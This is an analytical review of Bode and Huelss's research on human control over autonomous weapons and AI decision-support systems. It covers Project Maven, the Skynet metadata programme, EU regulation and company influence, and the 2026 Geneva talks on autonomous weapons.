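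The complaint that Bode and Huelss ignored the many successful uses of air defence is justified if the question is how often human control fails, because calculating a failure rate requires counting the successes too. Bode had a practical reason for studying accidents, since so much else about these systems is secret. But the claim about norms does not depend on a high failure rate. A crew that approves a correct target in six seconds may have exercised no more judgement than one that approves an airliner. Repeated success could also strengthen the norm by giving commanders less reason to question the operator's role. Accidents cannot show this, so Bode and Huelss would need evidence from routine operations and training.

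Highley was also right to object to the book's statement that nobody had questioned the integration of autonomy into air defences. The Navy's research after 1988 and the criticism of the Patriots are counterexamples. Bode and Watts more carefully say that experts recognised the problems and changed some practices, but that there was no fundamental reassessment of whether to keep adding autonomy. Highley inferred from the lack of public alarm that the danger was probably small. That does not follow, because most people know very little about how these systems work. But Bode and Huelss cannot treat public silence as proof of a silent norm either. They need to specify a result that would count against their theory, such as armed forces regularly returning decisions to operators after an accident.

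Another criticism is that the book relies heavily on law, even though it aims to look beyond it. This description is fair, since about half of the main text comes before the chapter on norms and deals largely with treaties, legal debates and past regulation. Legal and diplomatic documents are also easier to obtain than records of what crews do.

In their conclusion, Bode and Huelss favour openly debated norms as a way to stop the weakening of human control. Highley's last major objection was that they had not shown that norms formed without debate are dangerous. Better technology might correct the weaknesses of human-machine interaction faster than diplomats could, as the new Aegis displays were meant to do.

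Bode and Huelss reply on moral grounds that handing decisions over life and death to machines violates human dignity, even if the machines obey the law. Their own survey of the ethical debate weakens this argument. In chapter 1, they cite Amanda Sharkey, who studies the ethics of robots and warns against basing the case against AWS on dignity alone, because people disagree about what dignity means. An argument from accountability would be stronger. The book's account of Geneva shows how slow and evasive public debate can be. Delegates argued over final reports into the early morning, and vague wording made compromise easier. But outsiders can at least find out what each government defended and challenge it, which they cannot do when a navy settles the matter in a secret operating procedure.

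## Later work on AI targeting, companies and regulation

After the 2022 book, Huelss turned from studying the moment a weapon fires to studying the software that sorts information beforehand. *Transcending the fog of war* (Huelss, 2024) examines what happens to military judgement when people no longer look at the battlefield, or even at pictures of it, before they act.

Researchers on drone warfare had described a "scopic regime", an established way of seeing that also determines what counts as proof. Drone crews watch a target on video for hours, and the US military encouraged the idea of an all-seeing eye with names such as Gorgon Stare. Huelss argued that machine learning is reversing this development through "de-visualisation", a process in which seeing is no longer the basis of knowing.

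### From the eye to the sensor

In 1986 John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, introduced a model that divides a combat decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The Pentagon's plan for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), published in summary in March 2022, has three: "sense, make sense, act". Sensing means collecting and combining data from every available source. Making sense means analysing the data and predicting what an adversary intends, and the Pentagon wants machine learning to speed up the commander's decisions at this step. Machines would pass data to one another automatically. The plan has no separate step for deciding, which Huelss took as a sign that algorithms would do some of the judging.

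De-visualisation has three meanings in the article. First, people rely less on their own sight, whether they look directly or through a camera. Second, software selects the information they receive, so an operator sees a tidy map instead of the data behind it. Third, an opponent can deceive machine vision, so that the software detects something that is not there or misses something that is.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, uses software to mark objects in drone footage for analysts, which reduces how much footage people have to watch. Jack Shanahan, the general who led the project, wanted to spare people from staring at a screen for 11 hours at a time. Huelss accepted that an analyst still looks at the result, but asked how far the software now determines the picture that the analyst judges. The article does not compare Maven with the older method, though. Analysts also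 miss things late in a long shift, so less human watching does not necessarily mean worse knowledge.

The most detailed case is Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme revealed in 2015 by documents Edward Snowden had leaked. To find al-Qaeda couriers, the agency used software to search for suspicious patterns in phone metadata, the records of how people used their phones and where they travelled. The software displayed the results as coloured lines and dots on a map. The most suspicious profile reportedly belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The files listed Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda, but he had spent years reporting on the group and had interviewed Osama bin Laden.

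A reporter who travels to meet militants may leave much the same phone records as a courier who carries their messages. They differ in why they travel, which metadata does not record. Huelss argued that the clean lines on the map made an interpretation look like an objective observation.

Skynet is a good example of selective display but a poor one of declining sight. People could never see phone signals, so the software did not replace a human observer, and it gave people something to look at. Huelss also acknowledged that the programme's output did not directly trigger an attack. The leaked files contain a confident and apparently false label, but they do not show whether an analyst checked it.

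Some companies' products bring this kind of selection closer to the decision. In a demonstration video from April 2023, the software company Palantir showed an operator asking a large language model questions and the model recommending actions to choose from. Anduril, which according to Huelss took over Maven after Google withdrew in 2018, advertises software that presents "decision points – not noise". Huelss worried that filtering out the noise may also remove signs that distinguish a civilian from a fighter.

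### Plans, promises and reported use

Strategy papers describe the armed forces their authors want, and vendors have good reason to exaggerate what their software can do. Huelss noted that little information on JADC2 was available, and the article contains no observation of a crew or headquarters at work, yet its conclusions are sweeping. Huelss wrote that human vision would keep a role and that JADC2 would give commanders recommendations, but also that such initiatives "ultimately aim to replace human agency". The published strategy does not go that far. It describes speeding up commanders' decisions, which, at least on paper, leaves commanders in place.

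The break with the past is also less sharp than Huelss's term "post-scopic" implies. Armed forces have relied on radar since the Second World War, and the crew of the Vincennes was using displays when it misjudged an airliner in 1988, long before anyone used machine learning to identify targets. Speed was already part of Boyd's loop, since he advised getting through it faster than the enemy.

Huelss claimed that warnings about the weaknesses of machine learning had "virtually no platform" in official and military discussion. This is too strong. Huelss's own article mentions a Pentagon research programme from 2019 on protecting AI against deception. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, argued that AI might make the fog of war worse. Hughes was answering a call for ideas from Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, whom Huelss presented as leading voices of American optimism. The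 US Air Force's *AI For The Rest of Us* likewise warns that a flood of data will make it "hard to see and hard to know". Such warnings may have little effect on what the Pentagon buys, but they show that opinion within the military was divided.

Budgets are better evidence of intentions than slogans are. For the 2023 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested more than $130.1 billion for research and development, of which it earmarked $1.1 billion, less than one per cent, for AI. The share depends on what counts as AI. Bloomberg Government, which included every research programme with some machine-learning component, found requests of $5.2 billion for 2021.

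JADC2 was still under development in March 2026, when the EurAsian Times described it as a doctrine that Washington was "advancing". Maven continued after Google left the project, and in May 2025 Bode named it as one of the three most widely reported cases of AI in targeting decisions, along with systems in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. It is unclear from these accounts how much of the original vision works.

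Reports from wars support Huelss's main concern more firmly than the plans for JADC2 do. A UN submission published by the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, lists reported uses of AI decision support by Israel in Gaza, by both sides in Ukraine and by the United States against the Houthis. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, the Israeli military states on its website that an AI system generates recommended targets. Software therefore already influences which targets officers consider, but it is much harder to find out how carefully they examine its recommendations.

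### Decision support at the United Nations

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Huelss and four colleagues replied in April 2025 with AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*. The submission deals with AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a human. They argued that the diplomats in Geneva had concentrated on the end of the targeting process, when a weapon selects and attacks a target, although other software may already have narrowed the choice by then.

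The team described several ways a person can remain formally in charge but exercise little judgement. Automation bias leads people to trust a system's output even though they know it can be wrong. Anchoring bias keeps them too close to the first suggestion they receive. Time pressure makes both worse. A program that recommends actions also limits the options its user considers. When armed forces link many such programs, an officer may act on one output after another without ever judging the whole. The team argued that if approval becomes a formality, the software in effect plays an autonomous role.

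This matters for the law of war, which requires that someone be accountable for violations. The team added that people may feel less morally responsible for a death when a system recommended the target, and that a program trained on data from one setting may fail in another.

The submission is more cautious than Huelss's solo article, in which he foresaw a "unified technological agency" that both perceives and decides. The team instead wrote about distributed agency, the idea behind the HuMach project, and accepted that some combinations of people and machines give people more room for judgement. This view is easier to defend because it allows for the possibility that Maven frees an analyst to think, and leaves the effect of each system open to research.

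That research still has a narrow base. The submission draws on *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 review by three members of the group, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang. Bode later conceded that most public reporting covers only a few cases, but considered them varied enough to be representative. This is doubtful, because journalists learned about these systems through major wars, leaks and a staff protest, and routine use in an army at peace could look quite different.

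The team recommended that governments "map" their good and problematic practices, from design to the review after use. It also wanted researchers, companies and civil society to help develop operational standards. But mapping would require armed forces to disclose habits that reflect badly on them, and the submission offers them no particular incentive to do so. It also sets no minimum requirements, such as how much time an officer should get to examine a recommended target. The AutoPractices project worked on such questions with practitioners, and the Center for War Studies (2026) published one of its results in January.

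Others also support the proposal for a broader debate. According to HCSS's *Responsible by Design*, the UN Secretary-General and an international commission set up by the Dutch government have recommended a permanent dialogue on military AI. The commission also wants to prohibit AI from selecting and engaging targets autonomously.

In May 2025 Huelss published a solo chapter, *Contestation of Normativity in Military Practices and the AI Transformation*, in a volume on how norms evolve. Norms researchers use "contestation" for disputes over what a norm means or whether it applies. The chapter fills a gap in the earlier work, which covered how military practices spread more than disagreements among the people who carry them out. The most recent publication on Huelss's University of Southern Denmark profile is a December 2025 handbook chapter, written with Bode, on AI and the production of expertise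 in international relations. In April 2026 Huelss took part in a workshop on human-machine interaction in warfare, according to the university.

### Companies and the European Union

Bode and Huelss had already examined expertise in a 2023 article on how the EU tries to regulate military AI, a return to the subject of Huelss's doctorate-era research. They argued that companies influence the EU in two ways. Officials open a "front door" by inviting executives onto expert panels, such as the Global Tech Panel, and treating them as authorities on the rules for their own industry. Companies also have a "back door" because they design the technology and the EU's approach then has to follow from what they have built, so the EU takes rules from companies as well as making its own.

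Some of the evidence that invited experts influence regulation is slight. Bode and Huelss examined seven tweets by five panel members that the EU's diplomatic service had highlighted, with one tweet appearing twice. The selection indicates whom officials wanted to present as experts, but it cannot establish that anyone's advice changed a rule. Another EU expert group expressed support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, so inviting experts does not always weaken regulation.

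The back-door argument is more persuasive. It extends Huelss's earlier idea of operationalization from officials to engineers. Legislators can demand human oversight, but designers decide what appears on the screen, how long it stays there and whether the user can see the reasons for a recommendation. By the time regulators examine the product, armed forces may have trained staff to use it.

The EU still plays only a small role in regulating military AI, and its AI Act does not cover military uses. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) considers an extension to defence unlikely because the political trend is towards less regulation. Meanwhile, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that several EU-backed defence projects are working to build AI into future military equipment. Companies benefit from the exemption but may not have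 caused it, since national governments guard their control over defence and most would probably have insisted on it whatever the industry wanted.

Huelss's essay *Google's Brave New World? Big Tech, Military AI, and the Trump Effect* appeared online on 18 February 2025. Google had just dropped several promises from its AI principles. According to the Asia Times, the company had pledged not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms. The change came after President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on safe AI. Other companies moved in the same direction. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* describes a $200 million defence contract for OpenAI and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir joining the Army Reserve as officers.

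It is unclear how much of this was a "Trump effect". In their 2023 article, Bode and Huelss noted reports that Google was preparing a bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2021, when Biden was president. Google had therefore only partly withdrawn from military work after the Maven protest, even before Trump's return. His return may explain the timing of the change to the company's written principles better than the reason for it.

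Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* describes how the AI developer Anthropic resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. The dispute supports the back-door argument in one respect, since both sides assumed that a developer can set limits on military use. But it also shows that a government can punish a company for setting such limits, and that a company's rules may be stricter than the state's.

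### Three military powers and the Geneva talks

The AutoNorms team thinks the lack of binding rules leaves armed forces to set the standard. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) compared weapons development in China, Russia and the United States with what those countries' diplomats said in Geneva.

China supported a ban on autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. Under its 2018 position paper, a weapon counted only if it was lethal, operated without human control during the entire task, could not be stopped once started, killed regardless of conditions or targets, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Commanders would have little use for such a weapon. Meanwhile, China was developing loitering munitions that could reportedly fly autonomously and locate targets. The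 team thought that Chinese officials worried most about American military superiority and hoped a ban might restrain the United States.

Russia opposed any new rules. Its delegates called the debate premature because autonomous weapons were a future technology, but they also cited experience with existing systems to argue that autonomy makes weapons more precise. In 2022 they delayed the meetings with procedural objections. The team contrasted Russia's claims about precision with its attack on the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia in July 2022, when missiles that Russia called "high-precision" hit a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians.

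The American case fits the theory of practice best. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that American diplomats described as flexible and dependent on context. They offered the Phalanx and Aegis air defence systems as models of appropriate human-machine interaction. Here a government used weapons it had operated for decades to define what is acceptable in a negotiation on new rules. This is much more direct evidence than an accident record, although it also suggests that practice gets some of its influence from public argument.

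Because the Geneva talks work by consensus, any of these states could block a treaty, so Bode and colleagues proposed negotiating one elsewhere. The UN General Assembly can open negotiations by a two-thirds majority, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, or a group of willing states can draft a text, as happened with landmines. Bode and colleagues expected the main military powers to stay out at first, but thought a treaty could still make the weapons less legitimate.

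This proposal fits poorly with the theory, because if norms come mainly from what armed forces do, a treaty without the leading developers should have little effect on them. The team partly recognised the problem when it wrote that new principles would have to engage with norms "already set in practices". The team is relying on stigma, which works best against weapons that people can recognise. A landmine is easy to identify, but an observer often cannot tell whether a loitering munition chose its own target. The article opens with such a dispute. UN investigators suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down fighters in Libya without direct human control, while the manufacturer maintained that an operator has to press a button.

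The great powers have not become much keener on limits since 2023. Chinese delegates still insist on human control and on Geneva as the right forum, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Volpi Hiebert quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Creutz (2026) saw some momentum in May, when a cross-regional group of states was calling for negotiations, but warned in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that individual great powers could still block them.

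In November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed that experts should start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a legally binding instrument by 2026 (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

The decision weakens the view that the Geneva talks were at a dead end, and so part of the case for bypassing them. It does less to weaken the claim that practice moves faster than diplomacy. Navies began using air defences with fully automatic modes in the late 1970s, almost half a century before governments agreed to draft any rules. The mandate also concerns autonomous weapons, so software that only recommends targets could remain outside the rules.

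How the experts treat weapons already in service will test Bode and Huelss's argument better than this delay does. If they exempt air defences because so many states rely on them, existing practice will have limited the law much as Bode and Huelss predicted. But if they agree on requirements that force navies to change how crews supervise automatic modes, diplomats will have changed a practice that Bode and Huelss thought was largely outside diplomats' control.
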